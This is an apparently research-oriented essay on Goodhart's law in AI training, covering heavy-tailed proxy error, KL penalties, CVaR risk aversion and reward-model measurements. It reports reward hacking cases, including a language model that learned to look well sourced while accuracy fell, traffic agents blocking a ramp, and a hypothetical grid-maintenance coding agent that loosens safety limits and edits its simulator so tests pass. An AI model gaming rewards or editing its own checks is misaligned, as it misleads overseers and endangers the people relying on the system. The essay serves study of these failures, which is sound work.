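Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty cannot stop an agent from exploiting heavy-tailed error. Let the base policy's scores average zero and have a heavy upper tail. Choose a high threshold t and a number c, and construct a new policy that scores above t with probability c/t. Leave the relative probabilities unchanged among the scores below t, and likewise among those above it. The favored runs each score more than t, so they add roughly c or more to the average. If q is the base policy's own chance of exceeding t, the divergence is at most about

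(c/t) × log(1/q).

With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases, while the average score stays at c or above. Since c can be any number, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

The table shows the divergence in nats for c = 10.

| Base policy's chance of scoring above t | t = 1,000, exceeded in 1% of runs | t = 1,000,000, exceeded in 0.001% of runs |
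|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Standard normal | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

The result carries over to language models because they add one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues show that a model can therefore reproduce any reweighting of whole answers by choosing each token with the probability it has among the reweighted answers.

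If V is light-tailed, a small divergence cannot move its average far. For a normal V with a standard deviation of 2, a divergence of d nats changes the mean by at most 2√(2d), which is about 0.05 at 0.0003 nats. So the agent's score can be enormous while people get about what the base policy would have given them. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the term means only that optimization brings little or no improvement.

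The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence will both keep rising, which leaves room for V to rise too. They expect V to return to its base level if the developer instead maximizes a bounded function of the average score, minus the divergence. Once the score is near the point where raising it further adds nothing, the agent can improve only by reducing the divergence.

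Kwa and colleagues produced a failure of this type in training, using an error they had designed. They used a reward model's output as V and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often an answer contained the word "the". They then trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on the total, adjusting the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the answers were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the word dominated the answers, and the proxy score passed a billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this, so the run shows only that the failure can occur.

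### Selecting ever higher scores

The same division between heavy and light tails appears in a simpler model of optimization, in which the agent picks at random among outcomes with a proxy score of at least t. Kwa and colleagues assume that the error X is subexponential and independent of the true value V, and that V's upper tail is lighter than X's by a factor of more than t. Under these assumptions, as t rises, the average V of the selected outcomes approaches the average over all outcomes.

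The proof divides the possible values of V into ranges. When V is ordinary, X must supply nearly all of t, and the tail of X is so flat that a slightly higher V hardly improves the odds of reaching t. V and X are unlikely to both be moderately large, because one large term is a more likely way to reach t. V could also reach t by itself, but this is much rarer than X doing so.

A small example shows how quickly the advantage of a good outcome disappears. Suppose V is 2 or −2 with equal probability. The table gives the average V among outcomes that score above t, for errors with three kinds of upper tail.

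| Chance that X exceeds x | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| e^(−x) | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Standard normal | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the power-law error, a score of 10 is good evidence that V is 2, but a score of 1,000 is almost no evidence. With the normal error, an outcome with V = −2 is so much less likely to reach t than one with V = 2 that nearly all the selected outcomes are good. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of the last row. The average V of the selected outcomes grows without limit as t rises if V has no upper limit and the error is independent of V, with a tail that falls faster than any exponential. They prove a similar result for the KL penalty, where the optimal policy's average V grows without limit as β approaches zero if V and X are independent and both light-tailed.

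Kwa and colleagues used best-of-N selection to check what happens at finite levels of optimization. They drew V and the error X independently from chosen distributions, varied N from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials at each setting. V had a standard deviation of 2 and X usually had a standard deviation of 1, so V caused most of the ordinary variation in the scores. With normal errors, V rose steadily with N. With lognormal or Student's t errors, V rose at first and then fell in all six combinations they tried. In five of these, the decline began at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000, a divergence of only 3.6 to 5.9 nats. In the sixth, V peaked only near the largest N. When the error followed a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never raised V noticeably above zero.

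### When more optimization does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between U and V among the highest-scoring outcomes. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong if it becomes negative, because optimizing further then lowers V.

Let V be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the error X be independent of it. With exponential errors, the correlation between V and the score among outcomes above a threshold is exactly zero once the threshold is high enough, and the average V stops changing as the score rises. With normal errors and a normal V, the correlation also tends to zero as the threshold rises, but very slowly. Power-law errors make it negative. Given only that such an error exceeds x, its expected excess over x is proportional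 to x. Outcomes with a low V need a larger error to pass a high threshold, so those that pass overshoot it by more on average, and the worst of the selected outcomes tend to have the highest scores.

The harm here is a loss of earlier gains. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of V's, yet as selection tightens, the average V first rises and then falls back toward its level with no selection. They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be with a bounded V and power-law error. If the proxy's overall correlation with V is ρ, the average V may start to decline once we keep less than a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of the outcomes. That fraction is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

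This limit depends heavily on V being bounded. If V also follows a power law but has a thinner tail than the error, the same small error causes a decline only once selection is as strict as roughly one outcome in four million. If V has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top outcomes approaches 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable as the agent optimizes harder.

### When the error depends on the true value

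Most of these results assume that X is independent of V, and the assumption is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are normal and average zero at every true value. V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. A score of 20 could come from a V of 20 with no error, or from a V between −1 and 1 with an error of about 20, and the second is far more likely. V therefore does not rise above this range, however high the agent pushes the score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of V as 0, but it is 1, because a V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error than a V near 0, which makes it much more likely at very high scores. If the error were equally large at every V, V would grow without limit, so in this example the proxy fails because it is more accurate for excellent outcomes.

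Dependence can also make optimization harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which −V is exponentially distributed, so V is never positive. At every value of V, the error has mean zero and the same variance, but its upper tail is slightly heavier where V is lower. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the average V to minus infinity, because very bad outcomes are the most likely to have huge errors. Measuring only the error's mean and variance at each value of V would not reveal this difference in the tails.

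Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out two cases of dependence. In one, V and X are jointly normal with covariance k, and V has the larger variance. The average V above a high threshold m is then approximately

m × (var(V) + k)/(var(V) + var(X) + 2k).

With variances of 4 and 1, this is 0.8m when k is 0, 0.71m when k is 1, and m when k is −1. The covariance changes how much V rises per point of score, but V still rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the correlation between U and V among the top outcomes tends to zero.

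In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, V is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the error follows a power law, and low values of V tend to come with large errors. Selecting for high scores drives V toward zero, its lowest possible value, so optimizing leaves people worse off than not optimizing. They reserve "strong" for this outcome, a narrower use than in the 2024 paper.

As the score rises, average V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Among outcomes that score above 100, V averages about one ten-thousandth if the error's density falls as x⁻³, and about one hundred-millionth if it falls as x⁻⁵. With the lighter tail, only an extremely low V makes such a large error likely. When V and X are dependent, the weight of the error's tail is therefore not enough to judge the danger.

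In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the harmful regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because a real proxy's error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They add that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Their claim about the turning point is well supported, since that point depends on extreme errors that developers rarely observe. There is less support for treating the harmful regime as the default, because the theorems show what each kind of error leads to but not how common each kind is, and because independent power-law error only returns V to its average.

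### What the tails of reward models show

Kwa and colleagues measured the upper tails of two open reward models. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger model, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 answers written by the chatbot Llama 2. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on Llama 2's answers. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. The result on Llama 2's answers matters more, because a chatbot is a more realistic base policy than one that produces random tokens.

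Random samples seldom contain the most extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for inputs with unusually high rewards. It found only modest scores, on texts that the chatbot would almost never write. A policy that used the highest-scoring text in 1% of its answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence from the chatbot would exceed 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so rare texts with extremely high rewards could still exist.

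These results make it harder to explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found, in which the gold score fell as the proxy score kept rising. Light-tailed, independent error should not cause this. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error is not independent, since answers with large errors may have features that people dislike. They add that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that Gao's reward models might have differed from the open ones.

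The measurements also leave the lower tail largely unexamined. Starling's scores for the chatbot's answers were skewed to the left, meaning they stretched further below the typical score than above it. Because the experiment measured U and not V, we cannot tell whether the low-scoring answers were bad or Starling scored them too low.

Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed score U as strong evidence that the error X is also light-tailed. They accept that the true value V and the error could both have heavy tails that cancel out, but they do not expect this in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it may well happen. If V has a long lower tail and U does not, the same disastrous outcomes give X = U − V a long upper tail. For example, if a rating cannot fall below −30, an outcome worth −2,000 has an error of at least 1,970.

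El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their suggestion speculative, but it is plausible wherever people or models use a limited scale to judge answers whose consequences have no such limit. A light-tailed reward model is good evidence against enormous jackpots, but not against missed catastrophes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that the danger may depend mostly on whether V's upper or lower tail is heavier, and they leave open which is true of human values.

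### False alarms and real disasters at the bottom

The theorems about high scores also apply to low ones if the signs of the score U, the true value V and the error X are reversed. Suppose X and V are independent, and X has a heavy lower tail while V's is lighter by a factor of more than t. As the score falls toward minus infinity, the average true value of outcomes with that score approaches the overall average, so extremely low scores are mostly false alarms. If V has the heavier lower tail by the same margin, extremely low scores mostly belong to real disasters, and their average error approaches the overall average error.

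Statisticians have long known a closely related result about combining prior knowledge with an observation that conflicts with it. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) describes two cases. If the observation's error has a heavier tail than the prior, a sufficiently extreme observation has no effect on the conclusion, a result the paper traces to work by Dawid in 1973. If the prior has the heavier tail, the conclusion follows the observation. Here the prior is the distribution of V and the observation is the score. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) applies the approach to the class of distributions that Kwa and colleagues use. But *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi) cautions that the proofs cover only models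 far simpler than those in routine use.

How low a score must be before these limits are good approximations depends on how common each kind of extreme is and how heavy its tail is. The table compares two invented cases. For large t, the share of real disasters among scores below −t is approximately P(V < −t) / [P(V < −t) + P(X < −t)].

| Lower tails | Score below −100 | Score below −1,000 | Score below −10,000 |
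|---|---|---|---|
| V: 1/t³; X: 0.001/t² | 91% real | 50% real | 9% real |
| V: 0.001/t²; X: 1/t³ | 9% real | 50% real | 91% real |

In the first row, the error has the heavier tail, but most scores below −100 still come from real disasters. False alarms become the majority only below −1,000, and about two outcomes in a billion score that low. They would barely affect an agent that maximizes CVaR at 5%. The error's heavier tail would matter more if α were extremely small, or if the proxy's instrument failed more often.

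A second measurement can help to separate the two. Andrade and O'Hagan describe how much trust an observation deserves in a conflict by its credence, the power at which its density falls, which can differ between the left and right tails. When several observations agree, their credences add up, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose the prior for V has a credence of 6 in its lower tail, and each of two gauges that fail independently has a credence of 4. An extremely low reading from one gauge is probably a false alarm, but if both give the same low reading, their combined credence of 8 exceeds the prior's 6, and the disaster is probably real.

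None of this covers missed catastrophes, because they are very unlikely when the error X is independent of the true value V. In that case, if X exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an outcome worth −200 has a one in eight million chance of scoring above zero. Missed catastrophes become common when the error grows with the harm, as it does on a rating scale with a fixed minimum.

A KL penalty is also less reassuring if V has a heavy lower tail. Small divergences leave the average V almost unchanged only if V is light-tailed. If harm has a heavy tail under the base policy, the c/t construction applied to −V yields policies with almost no divergence and an arbitrarily low average V. A proxy would steer the agent away from these policies if it gave the disasters low scores, but toward them if it gave the disasters high scores.

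### How much CVaR gains from a heavy upper tail

The policy that exceeds t with probability c/t exploits the proxy only rarely, so its very high scores barely affect CVaR. If c/t is 1%, the worst 5% of the new policy's runs have the same distribution of scores as the worst 5.05% of the base policy's. If the low scores follow a normal curve, CVaR rises by about 0.004 standard deviations, while the average score can rise by any amount.

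To gain much CVaR, an agent has to score well in most of its runs, which costs more divergence. This leads to an upper bound that holds for any distribution of scores. Let the new policy have a divergence of at most d nats from the base policy, and let w be its CVaR at level α. CVaR is never above the cut-off VaR_α, so the new policy scores w or more with some probability p of at least 1 − α. Let q be the base policy's probability of doing the same. Sorting the runs into those that reach w and those that do not cannot increase the KL divergence, so

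d ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ p log(1/q) − h(p).

Here h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the binary entropy in nats. Solving for q gives q ≥ exp(−(d + h(p))/p). The right-hand side is smallest when p equals 1 − α, and h(1 − α) = h(α), so

q ≥ exp(−(d + h(α))/(1 − α)).

For d = 5 and α = 5%, q is at least 0.42%, so the new policy's CVaR cannot exceed the 99.6th percentile of the base policy's scores, however large the scores above that percentile are. If the base policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the new policy's CVaR is at most about 6.2, but its mean can be arbitrarily large.

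The bound weakens as α rises and the agent becomes less risk-averse:

| α, with d = 5 | Lowest possible chance that the base policy scores w or more |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61% |
| 5% | 0.42% |
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 50% | 0.0011% |
| 90% | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ |

At α = 100% CVaR is the mean, and the bound disappears.

For small α, an agent can nearly reach the bound by producing only answers in the top e⁻⁵ (0.67%) of the base policy's distribution. Its KL divergence from the base policy is then exactly 5 nats, and its CVaR is at or above the 99.3rd percentile. This is about as selective as choosing the best of N = 150 candidates. In most of the synthetic runs with heavy-tailed error, V began to fall when N was between about 100 and 1,000. CVaR with a modest KL limit may therefore stop the agent near the point where further selection would lower V, but a looser limit would let it go well past that point.

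Clipping the rewards also removes the incentive to chase jackpots, but it can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true objective, profit, is heavy-tailed. If the developer clips the agent's rewards to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to care about huge gains or losses. The return-capping method for CVaR limits only the gains, so the agent still has a reason to care about losses.

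Avoiding the base policy's bottom 5% takes a divergence of only 0.05 nats, while reaching its top 5% in every run takes log 20, or 3.0 nats. A risk-averse agent will therefore avoid the lowest-scoring outcomes early in its training. If these outcomes are real disasters, people gain a great deal from a small change in the policy. If they are false alarms caused by independent error, their average true value is close to normal, so people lose little when the agent avoids them. The loss is larger when the agent can avoid the false alarms only by giving up a whole valuable policy, as in the six-policy example.

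The bound also depends on whether the KL limit applies to each prompt or only to the average across prompts. A language model's average divergence can be 5 nats even if its divergence is 50 nats on a tenth of its prompts and zero on the rest. If the developer computes CVaR separately for each prompt, as Liu and colleagues do, the bound for those high-divergence prompts is too weak to offer any protection.

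Even where it is tight, the bound limits only the proxy score, not the harm. Any exploit that the base policy produces at least once in 148 runs can be made reliable within 5 nats, and a CVaR agent will choose it if its score is high enough. A policy could use the same 5 nats to raise the frequency of a disaster from one run in 10,000 to about 60% of runs. If that disaster has a high proxy score, the agent's CVaR can rise as the disaster becomes more common.

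## When optimization leaves the range the proxy was built for

So far U and V have had a single joint distribution, and the agent has only selected from it more or less strictly. Hard optimization can also create conditions the proxy wasn't built for, where the relation between U and V may change. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart and describe two causes. The proxy may be a simplification that works in ordinary conditions but becomes less accurate outside them, or it may be correct in ordinary conditions while the world works differently elsewhere. For instance, a formula relating wind speed to height can fit well near the ground and fail above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

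Gao and colleagues give an example of an oversimplified proxy. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn that length is good without limit. Suppose an answer of x hundred words is really worth x − 0.05x², but a reward model trained on answers of up to 200 words has learned the rule U = x.

| Length of answer | Proxy score | True value | Proxy error |
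|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 words | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2,000 words | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 3,000 words | 30 | −15 | 45 |

Under regressional Goodhart with normal errors, each extra point of score brings the same fraction of a point of true value, however high the score. In this example, an extra point brings nearly a full point of true value at first, nothing at 1,000 words, and a loss after that. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation. Bayesian reasoning can correct for regressional Goodhart, but extremal Goodhart involves a sharp change in behavior, which is harder to anticipate. Within the training data, the straight line is never off by more than 0.2. Risk aversion doesn't help either, because the score for a given length is certain.

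Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart was the main reason their gold scores eventually fell. Their evidence is indirect. The coefficient that measures the decline shrank smoothly as they used larger reward models, which they interpret as a gain in robustness.

### The case that disasters score well

Whether a risk-averse agent accounts for a disaster depends on the disaster's proxy score. According to one argument, disasters score near the top of the scale. A capable agent learns to avoid unusual situations that score poorly, so high scores are overrepresented among the ones it enters. A disaster with a high score is a missed catastrophe, and CVaR gives it no weight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the evaluator has seen few examples of such situations, so superficial signs of quality largely determine the score.

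*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. The model learned to look busy and well sourced. By step 1,000 of training, its reward was about 0.50, but its share of exactly correct answers to held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how such failures depend on capability. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of these cases it dropped suddenly at a certain size.

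In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars joining a highway. The true objective is a short average commute, but the proxy is the average speed of traffic. Agents with smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Blocking the ramp keeps the average speed predictably high, so an agent that maximized the CVaR of average speed would probably do the same.

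Two of the other failures came from reducing a risk too far. In the COVID task, a larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use low, but the proxy left out the political damage this caused. In the insulin task, the proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Larger networks lowered the risk further, but for a patient who cares about expense, the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Risk aversion seems unlikely to correct an agent that is already too cautious.

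However, more capable agents are sometimes less prone to reward hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied language models that temporarily switched from reward hacking to solving problems properly, then went back to hacking. On easier problems, the model that solved more of them correctly never went back, while the weaker one still did. When the experimenters limited how many correct solutions counted in each training step, both models returned to hacking sooner. Greater skill can therefore make hacking less attractive if correct solutions earn enough reward.

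### How true value can fall while the proxy stays the same

True value can decline even if the proxy remains as accurate as before. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this by the limits on what an agent can do. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Average return is a linear function of these coordinates, and the available policies fill a shape with flat sides. An optimizer moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a side, then continues along that side.

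Suppose a robot has three hours for cleaning. An hour in the kitchen is worth 2 and an hour in the attic is worth 1, but the proxy swaps these values. Starting from no work, the proxy rises fastest if the robot adds two attic hours for every kitchen hour. The true value also rises, reaching 4 when the robot has spent one hour in the kitchen and two in the attic. No time is left, so the robot can raise the proxy further only by moving the kitchen hour to the attic. This raises the proxy from 5 to 6 but lowers the true value from 4 to 3, although neither objective has changed. Because the results are certain, a CVaR agent also ends up spending all three hours in the attic.

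The critical point is where true value starts to fall. In small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found that true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. An imperfect proxy therefore need not produce this pattern, though the experiments don't measure how common it is with real proxies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possibilities, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

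Karwowski and colleagues also devised a stopping rule. If the designer can bound the angle between the proxy and the true objective, training stops before any objective within that angle could start to fall. In the cleaning example, a bound of 37 degrees would stop the robot when it ran out of time, with a true value of 4, although three hours in the kitchen would be worth 6. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

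### How much a safe proxy would have to specify

The failures in these experiments were mostly mild. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most documented reward hacking is benign, but argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy would tend to cause a catastrophe. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.
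- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment and picks the policy with the highest average proxy score.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is bad says nothing about any other. They are also independent of what the agent can bring about.

True rewards lie between −1 and 1. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two reference values. The contemporary value is the best average a policy can achieve without knowing anything about the environment or what people want. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies still. The primordial value is the best average that results from skilled optimization of a reward unrelated to what people want, and it is usually much lower. Performance is catastrophic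 if it falls below a threshold T between the two values.

The theorem states that the agent can reach T only if the proxy contains at least

(1/p) × D(T‖m)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring it about. The number m is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and D(T‖m) is the KL divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities T and m. If T is 0.5 and m is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one in a billion chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will turn out to be possible, so the proxy has to identify a good one in each of about 1/p different cases.

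Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is prohibitive. They suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of them. But the divergence term measures only the information needed to find some safe outcome, which reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare. The 2.3 billion bits in the example are more than people could supply by comparing pairs of answers, at one bit per comparison, but far fewer than the text used to pretrain a language model contains. Some of the information in that text is about what people want.

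The assumption that outcomes are unrelated is also unrealistic, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a second version in which outcomes form clusters with equal true rewards, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that p would still be tiny because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This step is weak because an agent could nearly always reach a cluster as broad as "the power grid keeps running much as it does now", and the theorem would then require only a few bits.

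In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of a power grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that weak optimization can be useful. Under a mild condition, a proxy can contain arbitrarily little information and still improve on the contemporary value, provided a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to the harmless policies. These results do not rule out a safe agent whose designer keeps correcting the proxy while the agent acts.

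A catastrophe of this kind would be a by-product of pursuing some other goal, so it need not resemble the worst thing people can imagine. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates this with the building game Minecraft. If the blocks were arranged at random, the city a player had built would be gone, but the result would be very unlikely to contain anything the player detests. A proxy that penalizes recognizably bad things might not penalize such an arrangement at all.

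### The case that disasters score badly

Many physical disasters also stop the agent from earning points. A car that crashes does not reach its destination, and a plane that goes down in Riverraid scores no more points. In one of Pan's Riverraid tasks, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and also scored more, so the two objectives improved together. In tasks like this, the worst runs score lowest on both objectives, so an agent that improves its lower tail avoids real harm.

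Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 runs of the same policy. It was positive in three of the four environments they tested, even where training on the proxy moved agents to policies with higher proxy scores and lower true reward. Within one policy, the low-scoring runs therefore tended to be worse for people, as a user of CVaR would hope. This means the proxy can be informative in the lower tail of a policy's outcomes and still be misleading in the selection tail, although 30 runs are too few to show much about rare disasters.

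Reward functions for autonomous driving usually penalize crashes too little. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated, for each of nine published reward functions, how often a car could crash before staying parked would get more reward than driving. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still get more reward by driving.

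CVaR can partly make up for a penalty that is too small. Suppose a trip scores g if nothing goes wrong and −L if the car crashes, while staying parked scores 0. A risk-neutral agent will drive as long as the chance of a crash is below g/(g + L). An agent that maximizes CVaR will drive only if that chance is below α × g/(g + L), which is twenty times stricter at α = 5%. If the nine reward functions worked like this, the strictest would still favor driving at up to 100 times the drunk teenagers' crash rate with α = 5%, and matching that rate would take an α of 0.05%. But a heavy penalty can make a car that still drives badly stay parked, and a very small α would have the same effect.

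Training changes which disasters remain. Suppose that 1% of an untrained agent's runs end in disasters with very low scores and 0.01% end in disasters with ordinary scores. About 99% of its disasters then have very low scores. If training removes 99.9% of these and none of the others, only about 9% of the remaining disasters have very low scores. Checking the lowest-scoring runs may therefore find most disasters early in training but miss most of them later. Risk aversion speeds up this shift, even as it makes the agent safer.

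### When every collision costs the same

Some disasters lower the score no more than a minor accident would. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a fixed penalty for any collision as the simplest way to include safety in a driving reward, and cites many systems that use one. In *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), for example, the vehicle loses 5 points for any kind of collision and gains 10 for reaching the destination.

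Suppose the proxy gives 10 points for a completed trip and subtracts 10 for every collision, whether it dents a bumper or kills someone. People would also subtract 10 for a dent, but 1,000 for a death. With α at 5%, three ways of driving compare as follows.

| Way of driving | Collisions | Proxy mean | Proxy CVaR | True mean | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, on crowded streets | 4% of trips, all dents | 9.6 | 2 | 9.6 | 2 |
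| Fast, on open roads | 2% of trips, all fatal | 9.8 | 6 | −10 | −390 |
| Slow and careless | 60% of trips, all dents | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both kinds of agent choose the fast roads, where people die, but the risk-averse agent prefers them by 4 points and the risk-neutral agent by only 0.2. If a fraction p of trips ends in a collision, and p is no more than α, the proxy's CVaR is 10 − 10p/α. The risk-averse agent therefore gives collisions twenty times the weight they have in an average, but the formula does not include their severity. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that mistakes in human ratings get the same extra weight, so an error confined to low-scoring runs can do much more damage than it would under an average.

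The formula stops working once more than 5% of trips end in a collision. The worst 5% of trips are then all collisions, and CVaR stays at 0 even if collisions become more common. A careless driver who cut collisions from 60% of trips to 6% would raise the proxy mean from 4 to 9.4 without changing the CVaR. A risk-averse agent that starts out driving badly may therefore have no incentive to improve.

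An inaccurate penalty can still prevent the fatal choice. Both agents would choose the crowded streets if the penalty for a fatal crash were more than 20 points, although an accurate penalty would be 1,000. Some rewards in the 2024 review have a similar effect because they increase the penalty with the car's speed or the damage. A fixed penalty also works well enough if every way of driving has the same mix of minor and fatal collisions, because fewer collisions then mean fewer deaths.

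The power-grid example has the same problem if a nationwide blackout counts as one outage. Suppose the grid has 20 protective shutdowns a year, and looser limits would reduce that to 2 but add a 10% chance of a blackout each year. If each outage subtracts one point, loosening the limits improves the CVaR at α = 10% from −20 to −3. The blackout years score lowest under the looser limits, but still higher than any year under the original ones.

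### Caution about outcomes and caution about novelty

Risk aversion could still limit the damage if it kept the agent in familiar conditions, where the proxy is more accurate. It might do this because untried strategies often have variable results, and a CVaR agent gains little from a strategy that offers only a small chance of a very high reward. But the agent can respond to this variability only if its predictions include it.

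*One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) separates two kinds of uncertainty for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that aversion to chance does not keep an agent close to its data, so earlier risk-averse methods needed a separate technique to do that. The 2022 method trains several models of the environment and makes the agent averse to both chance and disagreement among the models.

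Without such a step, risk aversion can push an agent further into unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a delivery robot's usual route scores 10 on 90% of days and −20 on the rest, when traffic is bad. A new route lies outside its data, and its model predicts a score of 6.5 every day. The risk-neutral agent keeps the usual route, which averages 7. At α = 10%, the risk-averse agent compares 6.5 with −20 and takes the new route. It would do so for any constant prediction above −20, whatever the route is really like. (It might also try to gain control over the traffic, which would reduce the variation on the usual route.)

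Now suppose the robot has five models that it considers equally likely to be right. If four predict 16 for the new route and one predicts −31.5, the average is still 6.5 but the CVaR is −31.5, so the robot stays on the usual route. If all five have the same blind spot and predict 6.5, the new route passes again. Models that disagree only about where the robot will end up also offer no protection against a proxy that gives that place the wrong score.

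Smoothed predictions understate risk, and an unfamiliar option may look safe only because the model has too little data on it to predict any variation.

A developer can instead measure novelty directly. Pan and colleagues tried this by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagging large differences. They tested three detectors on five tasks and measured how often each one rated a problematic policy more suspicious than an acceptable one. These rates ranged from 45% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Pan and colleagues add that a detector used during training would have to withstand an agent optimizing against it.

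## Choosing a policy by its estimated lower tail

An agent usually has to estimate a policy's proxy mean and proxy CVaR from the scores of repeated trials, in the world or in a simulator. These estimates have errors separate from the proxy error X, and an agent that chooses the policy with the highest estimate will tend to choose one whose estimate is too high.

### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this disappointment occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, even though the option it belongs to is worth 0.

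The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. If estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the truly best option equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the true value of whatever the agent picked. The winning estimate is therefore too high on average, except when errors never change the choice.

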